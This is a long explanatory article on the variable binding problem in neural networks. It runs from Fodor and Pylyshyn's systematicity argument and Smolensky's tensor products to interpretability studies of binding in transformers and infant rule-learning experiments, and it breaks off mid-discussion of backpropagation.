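# The variable binding problem in neural networks and whether language models solve it

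## What variable binding is and why neural networks were thought to lack it

Variable binding is the linking of a variable to its current value. In algebra, x may stand for 7 in one problem and 12 in the next. Sentences bind words to roles in a similar way. The agent, the one who acts, is Mary in "Mary paid John" and John in "John paid Mary". People do this easily, even with words and objects they have never encountered together, and every ordinary computer program depends on it. Artificial neural networks consist of many simple units joined by weighted connections, and they learn by adjusting the weights. Most have no part dedicated to binding. From the 1980s onwards, critics in linguistics and cognitive science argued that such networks therefore could not account for language or reasoning. Language models, which are very large neural networks that learn to predict text, now handle many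 tasks that seem to need binding, and researchers have begun to look inside them to find out how.

A variable, also called a role, is a placeholder that can take different values, such as x or "the agent of the sentence". A value, also called a filler, is the item that the variable currently stands for. A binding is a temporary link between a variable and a value, or between an entity and one of its attributes, such as the link between Ana's cup and the color blue in "Ana's cup is blue". *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* quotes a definition by the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues, who describe binding as tying together a variable and "an arbitrary instantiation of that variable". Much of the later dispute is about the word "arbitrary", because a network that can bind only values from its training data does not fully meet this definition.

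### Two scenes with the same sum

Suppose one scene contains a red square and a blue circle, and another contains a blue square and a red circle. Give a network four units, for red, blue, square and circle, and write their activity as four numbers in that order. A red square is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle (0, 1, 0, 1). The simplest way to represent a whole scene is to add up the vectors for the things in it:

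red square + blue circle = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

blue square + red circle = (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

The two scenes produce identical sums, which show which features are present but not how they are paired. Any later part of the network that receives only the sum must respond to both scenes in the same way, so training cannot teach it to name the colour of the square correctly in both. This is true for vectors r, b, s and c of any length and with any values, because (r + s) + (b + c) and (b + s) + (r + c) add the same four vectors in a different order.

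Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this "superposition catastrophe" with a red apple and a green pear, and trace a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 work on early neural networks. One remedy is to give every combination its own unit, such as one for red squares and another for red circles. With ten colours and ten shapes, that takes 100 units instead of 20, and with ten sizes as well, it takes 1,000 instead of 30. The units for red squares and red circles also have nothing in common, so the network can no longer easily register that both things are red. Greff and colleagues conclude that a network needs to keep objects separate while describing them all in a common format.

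Roles and fillers raise the same difficulty as colours and shapes. If a network codes "Mary paid John" by adding up vectors for agent, patient (the one acted upon), Mary and John, it gets the same code as for "John paid Mary". *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* cites a review by Jerome Feldman that separates four binding problems: coordination, the subjective unity of perception, visual features and variables. The brain may well solve these in different ways, but adding vectors loses the pairings in both of the last two.

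### How a computer binds

A conventional computer avoids this problem by giving every variable an address. When a program executes x = 7, the computer sets aside a numbered cell of memory for x, say cell 1042, and writes 7 into it. To execute y = x + 1, it looks up x's address, reads the 7 stored there, adds 1, and writes 8 into y's cell. Programmers call retrieving a variable's value through its address "dereferencing." If the program later sets x to 12, 12 replaces 7 in cell 1042, and running y = x + 1 again gives 13.

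*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) explains that addressable memory separates a procedure from the values it works on, so the same procedure can run on any input. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022) gives the example of the rule that X barks if X is a dog. The variable lets one rule cover all dogs, including those nobody has met yet, whereas a system without variables needs a separate rule for each dog, such as one for Rei and another for Bue.

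A neural network has no such cells. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Greff and colleagues see this as the source of the problem, because architecture and weights largely determine how information flows through a standard network, whereas a binding must form when an input arrives and change when the input changes.

### The argument from systematicity

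In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this kind of worry into a general argument about the mind. They argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with neural networks, and defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much as in a computer.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. We don't find native speakers of English who can say one but not the other. A traveller who relies on a phrase book, however, could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn used the word systematicity for this connection between a speaker's abilities to produce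 and understand related sentences. They expected to find systematicity in animals without language too, and thought it would be very odd if a creature could be taught to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but never the picture in which the triangle is larger.

They explain systematicity by the way sentences are built from parts. Suppose a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make an English sentence. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, a speaker who knows these parts and the pattern can form four sentences, including "the girl loves John" and "John loves John". The systematicity of thought needs no further explanation if thoughts also consist of parts in roles. But if each thought is a single unit without parts, there is no reason why someone who can think that John loves the girl should also be able to think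 that the girl loves John.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the networks of the time lacked parts in this sense. They compared two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever a string of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The longer string contains the shorter one, and the rule works for any P and Q. In the connectionist machine, one node stands for "A and B", another stands for A, and activity in the first excites the second. The label on the first node is complex, but the node itself has no parts. Its connection to the A node does not help the network infer C from "C and D".

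They also considered fixing this by building the role into the feature. "John loves Mary" would become the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, which differs from the set for "Mary loves John". But this fails when there are two events. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" both yield John-agent, Bill-agent, loves, hates, Mary-patient and Sally-patient. This is the same problem as with the square and the circle, but with events instead of objects. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would separate the two cases, but the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences. John-agent and John-patient would also be unrelated primitives, which would leave unexplained why anyone who can use one can use the other.

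Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could have structured symbols if someone used it to implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a "language of thought", Fodor's term for a system of mental symbols with a grammar, they offer no alternative to the Classical view.

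Several of these steps are open to question. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument depends on connectionists doing without structured representations, when a number of them had already tried to build such representations in networks. The premise about people may also be too strong. Fodor and Pylyshyn were uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are, and the meaning of an idiom such as "kicked the bucket" is not built from the meanings of its words. Their argument also concerns what an architecture guarantees. A network whose design permits gaps in systematicity may still have very few after training, and only experiments on the trained network can show whether it does. The second half of the dilemma does not count against what such a network can do, because a network that has learned to implement something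 like variables and addresses can bind.

### Jackendoff's four challenges

In 2002, the linguist Ray Jackendoff set out the problem in more detail as four challenges for any account of how neurons could support language. He drew heavily on Marcus, who had argued the point about variables using experiments with infants and networks. *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, by Gayler, and *Neural blackboard architectures of combinatorial structures in cognition*, by van der Velde and de Kamps, reply to each of his challenges with examples.

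The *massiveness of the binding problem* refers to the large number of bindings that language requires, compared with textbook cases from vision that involve a few objects with a few attributes. Jackendoff analysed the sentence "The little star's beside a big star" at the levels of sound, syntax, meaning and spatial layout. Gayler counted roughly 130 elements in that analysis and 160 relations between them. A listener has to combine these in the time it takes to understand the sentence, and the combination is often new. There are too many possible sentences for each to have its own neuron. Van der Velde and de Kamps note that an average English-speaking 17-year-old knows more than 60,000 words, enough for some 10²⁰ sentences of up to 20 words. One word may also need several bindings at once. In "The cat that the dog bites chases the mouse", the cat is the victim of the biting and the agent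 of the chasing.

*The problem of 2.* The same sentence contains the word "star" twice. If "star" always excites the same group of neurons, its second occurrence just excites that group again, and nothing marks which star is the little one. Gayler writes this as star + star = 2 star, which represents a stronger star rather than a pair of stars. Van der Velde and de Kamps object to the idea that the brain keeps several copies of each word, because knowledge would be split among the copies. If the cat that chases mice excites one copy of "cat" and the cat that dogs bite excites another, the two facts would be stored as if they were about different kinds of animal.

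Tying each star to its own attribute does not fully solve the problem either. If multiplication represents binding and addition combines the results, a scene with a little star and a red star is coded as (little × star) + (red × star). This equals (little + red) × star, which is also the code for one star that is both little and red. To distinguish the two scenes, the network needs a separate tag for each object in addition to its attributes.

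A well-known proposal from neuroscience, that neurons mark what belongs together by firing at the same time, also fails when there is repetition. In a model by Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde, the node for Mary fires in step with the node for "recipient", and the network can infer from "John gives Mary a book" that Mary owns a book. But if the sentence continues "and Mary gives John a pen", the nodes for John and Mary each fire in step with both "giver" and "recipient". Van der Velde and de Kamps point out that this pattern is the same as for "John gives Mary a pen and Mary gives John a book".

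*The problem of variables.* If x gives z to y, then y owns z. In logical notation, give(x, y, z) implies own(y, z). A child hears this only in particular cases, such as John giving Mary a book, yet easily concludes that Harry owns a broom after Dumbledore gives him one. To reach that conclusion, the child needs a rule with variables and a way to assign Harry and the broom to them, because a list of known cases could not supply it.

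*Working memory and long-term memory.* Someone who hears that John gave Mary a book can use the fact at once and may also recall it a week later. Neuroscientists generally assume that working memory consists of continuing activity in neurons and long-term memory of changed connections between them. Jackendoff held that both must contain the same structure and work the same way. He added that people often learn a fact after hearing it once, whereas conventional neural networks adjust their connections gradually, over many repetitions. Language models have a similar divide between facts in their input text, which exist in temporary activity, and facts from training, which exist in the weights.

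Both replies claimed to meet all four challenges. Van der Velde and de Kamps proposed a "blackboard" of neural structures to which word assemblies attach temporarily. Gayler relied on an algebra of long vectors descended from Paul Smolensky's 1990 tensor products, which bind roles to fillers by multiplying their vectors. But in both cases the designer supplied the binding operation, and Gayler acknowledged that no existing system of this type could yet compose structures freely as the input required.

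### Domain-specific and domain-agnostic binding

A network may bind digits to letters in short programs but fail with names in sentences, so it would be misleading to say simply that it can or can't bind. Binding is *domain-specific* if it works only for the kinds of symbols, roles, formats or media on which the network learned it. It is *domain-agnostic* if one mechanism works for any symbols, roles, format or medium. These working definitions mark the ends of a scale. Computer memory is close to the domain-agnostic end, since a cell can hold a number, a name or part of an image equally well. A table of memorised cases is at the domain-specific end. Four kinds of test help to place a network on this scale.

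| Test | The network has learned from | It then meets |
|---|---|---|
| New values | x = 7, x = 3 | x = blicket |
| New roles or relations | who paid whom | who taught whom |
| New formats | sentences such as "Ana's cup is blue" | a table with owners in one column and colours in another |
| New media | written descriptions of cups | photographs of cups |

The tests are independent. A network might accept any new word as the value of x and still fail when the same information comes in a table.

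A network that has never learned to process photographs will fail the test of new media for reasons unrelated to binding, so an experimenter should first check that it can recognise the cups and colours one at a time. A network could also pass in two formats by using a separate mechanism for each, whereas domain-agnostic binding is defined as a single mechanism. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. Large language models are also difficult to test because their training text is so vast that few values, relations or formats are certain to be new to them.

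### Stated and inferred bindings

The term "binding" is used for two different tasks. In the first, the text states the binding and the model has to retrieve it. For example, given "Ana's cup is blue. Boris's cup is red. What colour is Ana's cup?", the model must select the colour of Ana's cup rather than Boris's.

In the other, nobody states what the variables are. Consider these examples, each with two words on the left and the correct answer on the right:

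sparrow, hammer → hammer

wrench, owl → wrench

robin, saw → ?

The answer is "saw", because the rule is to choose the tool, although the word "tool" appears nowhere. Both examples are needed to infer this rule, since the first alone would also fit "choose the second word" and the second alone would also fit "choose the first word". "The tool in the pair" is a latent symbol, meaning a variable or category that no example names and that the model must infer from the examples jointly. After inferring the variable, the model must still find its value in the new pair.

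A model could retrieve stated bindings very well but be poor at finding latent ones, and we can't tell from a failure on the second task alone which step went wrong. Greff and colleagues similarly note that the structure a network needs is often not known in advance, so the network has to infer it or adapt it to the task.

### How a transformer moves information

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token.

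The model turns each token into a vector and keeps one vector for each position in the text. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from a vector and adds the result to it, rather than replacing it. The running total at a position is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

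Within a layer, *attention heads* carry information from one position to another. A typical model has several heads in every layer, and each has its own learned weights. With these a head computes three vectors from the residual stream:

- a *query* at the position that is to receive information, which serves as a description of what to look for;
- a *key* at every position up to and including that one, which serves as a description of what is available there;
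- a *value* at each of the same positions, which is the content the head will copy if it attends there.

(This "value" is a vector inside the model and has nothing to do with the value of a variable.) The head compares the query q at position i with the key k at each position j by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides the result by the square root of d, the length of these vectors:

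score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with higher scores receiving much larger weights. For just two positions with scores of 4 and 1, the weights would be about 0.95 and 0.05. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, maps the result back to the size of the residual stream and adds it at position i. The other main component of a layer, the feedforward network, works on each position separately and also adds its result to the residual stream.

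This bears on the old objection because a transformer's learned weights are fixed after training, like those of any other network, but its attention weights are not. The model computes them anew for each text, so information can take different routes for different inputs. Each token also has its own vector, so the model does not have to add a whole scene into one vector. Greff and colleagues class self-attention models as networks with separate slots for separate objects. Wu and colleagues compare the residual stream to a computer's read and write memory, in which attention heads learn to use particular parts of the vectors as addresses.

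This makes binding possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose that a head at the end of the text about the cups has to fetch Ana's colour. Its query can find the token "blue" only if that token's key contains some information about Ana, which an earlier head must have put there. The architecture does not force training to produce this arrangement, and a model might do well enough with a cruder rule, such as choosing the colour that the text mentions first.

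A language model can often perform a task on a new item when the prompt, the text that a user supplies, contains a few worked examples. This ability, called *in-context learning*, also matters for inferred bindings. The weights do not change, so whatever the model picks up from the examples has to exist in its temporary activity. Researchers call each worked example a shot, so the puzzle about tools was a 2-shot prompt.

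### Probes, patching and ablation

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal state. For example, they might run a model on thousands of sentences about people's cups, record the residual stream at each owner's name, and train the probe to predict the colour of that person's cup from the recorded vectors. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain information about the colour.

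Even when a probe finds information in a model's representations, the model may not use it. The probe is trained separately and can pick up a pattern that no later layer responds to. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates this with synthetic data in which a linguistic property was random noise with respect to the network's task. Probes still recovered the property well above chance, so the network had encoded it incidentally. Studies that test what models use have had mixed results. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes one study that used a probe to alter a model's representations and concluded that the model did use the features. Another removed properties such as parts of speech from the representations and concluded that models do not always use what probes find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to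 generate hypotheses, which experimenters can then test by intervening in the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also urge researchers to consider carefully what they may conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

*Activation patching* is the main way to intervene. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and observes the output. For example, one program might set x to 7 and y to 3 and then query x, while a second differs only in setting x to 5. The experimenter runs the model on the first program but, at a chosen layer and position, inserts the state from the second. If the answer changes from 7 to 5, that state carried the value of x to the output. If the answer remains 7, the model did not rely on that state for the value, even if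 a probe can read the number there. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as two names for this operation, although some researchers use "activation patch" more loosely.

What patching shows depends on the direction of the copying. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes patching from a clean run into a corrupted one, where the experimenter has altered the input, from patching the other way. If a clean state restores the right answer in a corrupted run, that state is sufficient for the behaviour, at least in that setting. If a corrupted state destroys the right answer in a clean run, the model needed the state it replaced.

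*Ablation* means switching off a component to see whether the model can still do the task. The experimenter may set the component's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many inputs, with random noise, or with its output on some other input. The choice can affect the result. For example, later layers may fail just because a vector of zeros is unlike anything they received in training. If the model still does the task, the component may nevertheless contribute to it. When two attention heads both carry Ana's colour to the end of the text, the model can lose one of them and still answer "blue".

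## Binding built by hand: Smolensky's tensor products

Two years after Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published tensor product binding, a method for putting variables and their values into a single pattern of activity. It replaces the sum that made the two scenes of coloured shapes indistinguishable with a sum of products. A designer chooses all the vectors in advance, so the network has nothing to learn.

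### Binding by multiplication

The scheme has four steps.

1. Give every role a vector r and every filler a vector f.
2. Bind a filler to a role by taking their outer product, written f ⊗ r. This is a table of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of f times the j-th number of r.
3. Add up the tables for all the bindings. The total, S, represents the whole structure.
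4. To find the filler of a role, multiply S by the role's vector. Each row of S yields one number of the answer: multiply the row by r entry by entry and add up the products.

For the coloured shapes, let the shapes be roles and the colours fillers, with square = (1, 0), circle = (0, 1), red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1). The two scenes are then:

```
red square     blue circle     first scene
| 1  0 |    +   | 0  0 |    =   | 1  0 |
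| 0  0 |        | 0  1 |        | 0  1 |

blue square    red circle      second scene
| 0  0 |    +   | 0  1 |    =   | 0  1 |
| 1  0 |        | 0  0 |        | 1  0 |
```

The totals now differ. Multiplying the first by the vector for "square" gives (1, 0), which is red, and multiplying the second by the same vector gives (0, 1), which is blue. The role vector works like an address in a computer's memory, and the multiplication retrieves what is stored there. The bindings exist only in the network's activity, so they can change from one scene to the next while the weights stay fixed.

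Step 4 works because multiplying f ⊗ r by some role vector q returns f, scaled by the dot product r · q. With two bindings, asking for the first role gives:

S r₁ = (r₁ · r₁) f₁ + (r₂ · r₁) f₂

If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the first dot product is 1 and the second is 0, which leaves exactly f₁.

### When roles overlap

Suppose the vector for "circle" is (0.6, 0.8) instead. It still has length 1, but its dot product with "square" is now 0.6. The first scene becomes:

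```
red square     blue circle       first scene
| 1  0 |    +   | 0    0   |   =   | 1    0   |
| 0  0 |        | 0.6  0.8 |       | 0.6  0.8 |
```

Multiplying by "square" gives (1, 0.6), which is red plus 0.6 of blue. A later part of the network that picks the closest colour will still choose red. But interference adds up: if the scene also contains a blue triangle, with triangle = (0.6, −0.8), the same multiplication gives red plus 1.2 of blue, and the network chooses blue for the red square.

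A designer can sometimes remove the interference by using a separate vector to read out each role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) explains that this vector must have a dot product of 1 with its own role and 0 with every other role. For "square" in the scene with two shapes, it is (1, −0.75), and multiplying the total by it gives exactly (1, 0). Such vectors exist exactly when the role vectors are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others). Three vectors of two numbers each can't be independent, so exact recovery requires each role vector to have at least as many numbers as there are roles.

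### The cost of nesting, and ways to avoid it

In "Ana knows that Mary paid John", a whole clause fills a role in a larger one. Tensor products can represent this by treating the table for the inner clause as a filler and multiplying it by another role vector. Each level of nesting multiplies the size by the length of a role vector. If fillers have 100 numbers and roles have 10, a simple clause takes 1,000 numbers, a clause inside a clause takes 10,000, and one more level takes 100,000.

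Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, introduced in 1991, keep the size fixed by adding the entries of the table along its diagonals. With the 2-by-2 tables above, the top-left and bottom-right entries add up to the first number of the result, and the other two entries add up to the second. The first scene becomes (2, 0) and the second (0, 2), which are still distinct. However, a red square alone and a blue circle alone both become (1, 0). Holyoak and Hummel (2000) point out in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture* that many different tables compress to the same vector, so the bindings cannot be recovered uniquely. Designers make such collisions unlikely by using long random vectors and comparing each noisy answer with a list of known fillers, but the noise grows as they add more bindings.

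Holyoak and Hummel preferred binding by synchronous firing, which they used in their own model of reasoning by analogy. It takes no extra units, however many roles a filler might have. But its capacity is limited, because each binding needs a separate time slot within a repeating cycle. If a cycle lasted 25 milliseconds and groups had to fire 5 milliseconds apart, only five groups would fit. The bindings also vanish when the firing stops, so they added a second, static code for long-term memory.

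They had a further objection to tensor products, about the identity of fillers. The similarity of two bindings, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is the product of the similarities of their parts:

cos(f ⊗ r, f′ ⊗ r′) = cos(f, f′) × cos(r, r′)

With the original vectors, a red square and a red circle have a similarity of 1 × 0 = 0, so comparing their tables doesn't show that both things are red. Under synchrony, by contrast, the same units for red are active in both cases. Overlapping role vectors would raise the similarity to 0.6, but the same overlap caused the interference, so the designer has to trade similarity against interference. The objection matters less if the network recovers a filler before using it, because multiplying by the right role vector returns the same vector for red in both cases. It still matters for any part of the network that compares whole structures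 directly.

### Is this only an implementation?

Tensor products give a network the structured representations that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, but they also expose it to the other half of their dilemma, the objection that it merely implements a symbolic program. Smolensky first replied in 1988 that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice match them only approximately. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-wrote, defends this view under the name "limitivism" but leaves open whether the limit is one of network size, amount of training, numerical precision or something else. The scene with the blue triangle is an example of the mismatch. A symbolic machine would never call a red square blue because two other shapes are blue, and nobody could predict this mistake without knowing the vectors.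 A role can also hold a blend, such as 0.7 of red and 0.3 of blue, which has no counterpart in a system where each variable has one discrete value.

A critic can answer that memory chips make errors too, and that engineers explain these by physics without concluding that programs are only approximations. The dispute therefore depends on whether the departures from symbolic behaviour are useful. McCoy and colleagues concede that these departures may be just noise, but suspect that they help networks combine strict rules with the fuzzier, statistical side of language. Holyoak and Hummel did not object to treating networks as implementations of symbol systems. They took it as established that the mind is a symbol system, and wanted to know how a network of neurons could be one.

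### A transformer compiled from a symbolic program

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, applied these ideas to the architecture of current language models. They did not train a network but wrote a symbolic program and compiled it into weights. The program completes templates from a single example, as in:

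B C V D E → D E V B C

F G V J K L → ?

The answer is J K L V F G, because the template is x V y → y V x. Nobody tells the network which symbols belong to x and y, or how long their values are.

The program first labels the symbols. V occurs in both the example and the new question, so it must be a fixed part of the template. B C and D E occur on both sides of the example but not in the new question, so they are values of variables, and the program labels them slot 1 and slot 2. It then labels F G slot 1 and J K L slot 2 because they come in the same order around V.

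The program writes the answer by switching between two operations. The first starts a new slot by checking the right-hand side of the example to see which slot comes next, then copying that slot's first symbol from the new question. Slot 2 comes first, so the answer begins with J. The second operation continues a slot by finding where the symbol it just wrote appears in the new question and copying the symbol after it, which adds K and L. The program then writes V and slot 1.

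Smolensky and colleagues wrote the program in their Production System Language, in which each rule has a condition and an action. For example, if a symbol in the example's answer matches one in its question, a rule might give the answer symbol the same slot label. Each rule becomes one layer with one attention head. The head's query contains the values that the condition requires, the keys contain the values at each position, and the value vector of the matching position carries out the action. The program has 29 rules, so it needs 29 layers.

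At each position, the residual stream is divided into registers for variables such as the symbol, its slot and its place in the prompt. Each register has one unit for each possible value, and only one unit is on at a time. This is a tensor product with the simplest vectors, like (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first example, so the bindings do not interfere.

The team tested the compiled network on 1,000 prompts of each of four kinds and trained six ordinary networks from scratch on the same task. The trained network closest in design to the compiled one was a small transformer that also had attention but no feedforward layers.

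| Prompts | Compiled network | Trained attention-only transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 100% | 99.9% |
| New symbols | 100% | 0.7% |
| Slots of 7 symbols (training had 1, 2 or 4) | 100% | 71% |
| Templates with 7 slots (training had 1, 2 or 4) | 100% | 33% |

The new symbols had appeared in the transformer's training only in prompts to repeat a single symbol. The model was almost perfect on familiar symbols but failed almost completely on the new ones, which shows how domain-specific its binding was. Smolensky and colleagues also gave the task to 12 pretrained language models in September and October 2024. GPT-4 did best, with 75%, but all 12 are now far out of date.

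The construction proves that attention can bind variables by rule, for any symbols in its vocabulary and for values of varying length. Smolensky and colleagues also showed how to translate any Turing machine into their language, so a compiled network can compute anything computable if it has enough positions and can repeat its layers as often as necessary.

These proofs apply to a modified transformer. Its heads attend to exactly one position instead of taking a weighted average, and each layer resets every register to a single value. It can repeat a block of layers until nothing changes, and it passes the complete state of one position to the next, whereas a standard language model passes on only the chosen token. The program also avoids Jackendoff's "problem of 2" without solving it, by requiring that no symbol occur twice within a question or within an answer. A template with two pairs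 of brackets therefore needs two different kinds of bracket.

Smolensky and colleagues stress that their results concern what transformers can compute, not what they can learn. Training might never find these weights, or might find a different solution. But the compiled network gives researchers specific things to look for in trained models, such as a head whose attention follows the pattern of one of the 29 rules.

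### Tensor products in trained networks

In 1990 Smolensky considered the learning methods of the time too weak for networks to learn representations of language. He expected that if they ever did, explaining the result would take an analysis like his own. McCoy and colleagues carried out such an analysis with a method called DISCOVER. They first choose a set of roles and fillers that might describe the inputs. They then fit the formula

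W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

to the vectors that a trained network produces, adjusting f, r, W and b until the match is as close as possible. W and b allow the table to be stretched, rotated and shifted. Finally, they put the formula's vectors in place of the network's own and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right output.

They began with small networks that reversed lists of letters, using letters as fillers and positions as roles. When they counted positions from both ends of the list, the networks produced the correct output from the substitute vectors at least 99.98% of the time. When every letter had the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, the substitutes failed. The pattern held for four architectures and three tasks, with average accuracies of 97% or more. A scheme with 729 roles, based on neighbouring letters, did worse than the two-ended scheme with 21,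 so extra parameters do not explain the success.

The most direct evidence from a large model comes from GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. McCoy and colleagues gave it problems in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. At every layer, they replaced its vectors for the parts of the input that varied between problems with tensor-product approximations. With roles tailored to each task, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. They also edited single bindings by subtracting one product and adding another. In the code problems, x and y each stood for a list of letters, and the prompt asked for the result of applying a function to one of them. An edit that moved a letter from one list to the other changed the answer as predicted 95% of the time. In a sentence about economists who stopped some polite tourists, an edit could make the model respond as if the economists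 were the polite ones. Edits of 31 types succeeded 90% of the time on average. These results show that the model uses the tensor-product structure, which a good fit alone would not have shown.

A good fit also does not show that roles and fillers are separate. A network might have an unrelated vector for every pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", and the formula could still reproduce them all. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found this problem in a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Their probe treated the 64 squares as roles and the state of each square as its filler, and it read the board with 99% accuracy. But the same kind of probe also reached 99% on artificial data in which every pair of square and state had its own random vector. The better evidence was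 that squares close together on the board received similar role vectors, much more similar than with the artificial data. Lee and colleagues still decline to claim that the model itself represents the board as a tensor product.

McCoy and colleagues tested for separate roles and fillers by leaving some pairs out of the fitting. For example, they might fit the formula without any list that has C in third place, then use it to predict the network's vector for such a list. If pairs had unrelated vectors, the best possible strategy would be to guess how the letters from the omitted pairs were arranged, which succeeds one time in six with three letters. The formula did much better in nearly every case, but not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS or for one of the small transformers.

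These results do not show that trained networks compute outer products. McCoy and colleagues studied the form of the vectors, not how the network produces them, and their formula also covers Plate's scheme and the other main schemes based on multiplication. The researchers also chose the roles, for tasks with a fixed and well-understood structure. When Zhang and McCoy fitted the same formula to sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, it accounted for over 90% of the variation in models designed to turn sentences into vectors, but for general language models the figure was only somewhere above 60%.

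A finding by McCoy and colleagues supports Smolensky's view that the symbols are approximate. They trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector at the final full stop. It succeeded 71% of the time with vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% of the time with the formula's versions of those vectors. They conclude that the model has the structure in a noisy form, which the formula cleans up.

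The test with unseen pairs withheld them only from the formula, since the network had been trained on them. It therefore gives little evidence about how a network handles a combination that is new to it. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it appeared as the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic vectors only for the combinations in their training data.

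## Rules applied to new symbols: infants, early networks and a memory network

Kim and Linzen's networks made errors when a familiar word appeared in an unfamiliar role. A harder test uses words the learner has never encountered. In 1999, Gary Marcus and three colleagues gave such a test to seven-month-old infants, and Marcus argued that the popular neural networks of the time could not pass it.

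### Seven-month-olds and nonsense syllables

Each infant listened for about two minutes to a synthetic voice speaking three-syllable "sentences". In the first experiment, some infants heard sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard the pattern ABB, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The voice spoke 16 different sentences, each three times. The infants then heard test sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" (ABA) and "wo fe fe" (ABB).

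To measure attention, the researchers flashed a light to one side of the infant. Once the infant turned towards it, a loudspeaker behind the light repeated a test sentence until 15 seconds had passed or the infant had looked away for two seconds. The researchers expected infants who had learned the pattern to look longer when a sentence broke it.

| Patterns | Mean looking time, familiar pattern | Mean looking time, other pattern | Infants who looked longer at the other pattern |
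|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, with speech sounds controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

The second and third experiments controlled for simpler explanations. Both "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" have a consonant made without the vocal cords (unvoiced) between two made with them (voiced). Infants might have learned this sequence instead of the ABA pattern. In the second experiment, all the training syllables therefore began with voiced consonants, so they gave no information about the order of voiced and unvoiced consonants in a test sentence such as "ba po ba". The third experiment compared two patterns that both contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing a repetition. They could still have done so by attending only to the last two syllables. But even to notice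 a repetition of new syllables, an infant has to store one syllable and compare the next with it.

Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants learn rules with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". Knowing which syllables tend to follow others would not have helped the infants, because none of the test syllables had occurred in training.

The infant finding is less certain than it appears in the table, because later studies of rule learning in infants had mixed results. When four laboratories repeated the first experiment with 96 infants and the original recordings, they found no difference in looking time between the two patterns. The challenge to neural networks remains, however, because adults can clearly extend such patterns to new words.

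### Why new syllables defeated recurrent networks

Marcus tried the infants' task on the simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman had introduced in 1990. This network receives one word at a time and predicts the next. It also receives a copy of its previous internal state, which gives it some memory of earlier words. Each word had its own input unit and output unit. After training on ABA sentences, the network could not predict the final "wo" in "wo fe wo".

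Marcus, in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, traces this failure to the way such networks learn. The standard training method, backpropagation, changes the weight of the connection from unit i to unit j by

Δw = η × δⱼ × xᵢ

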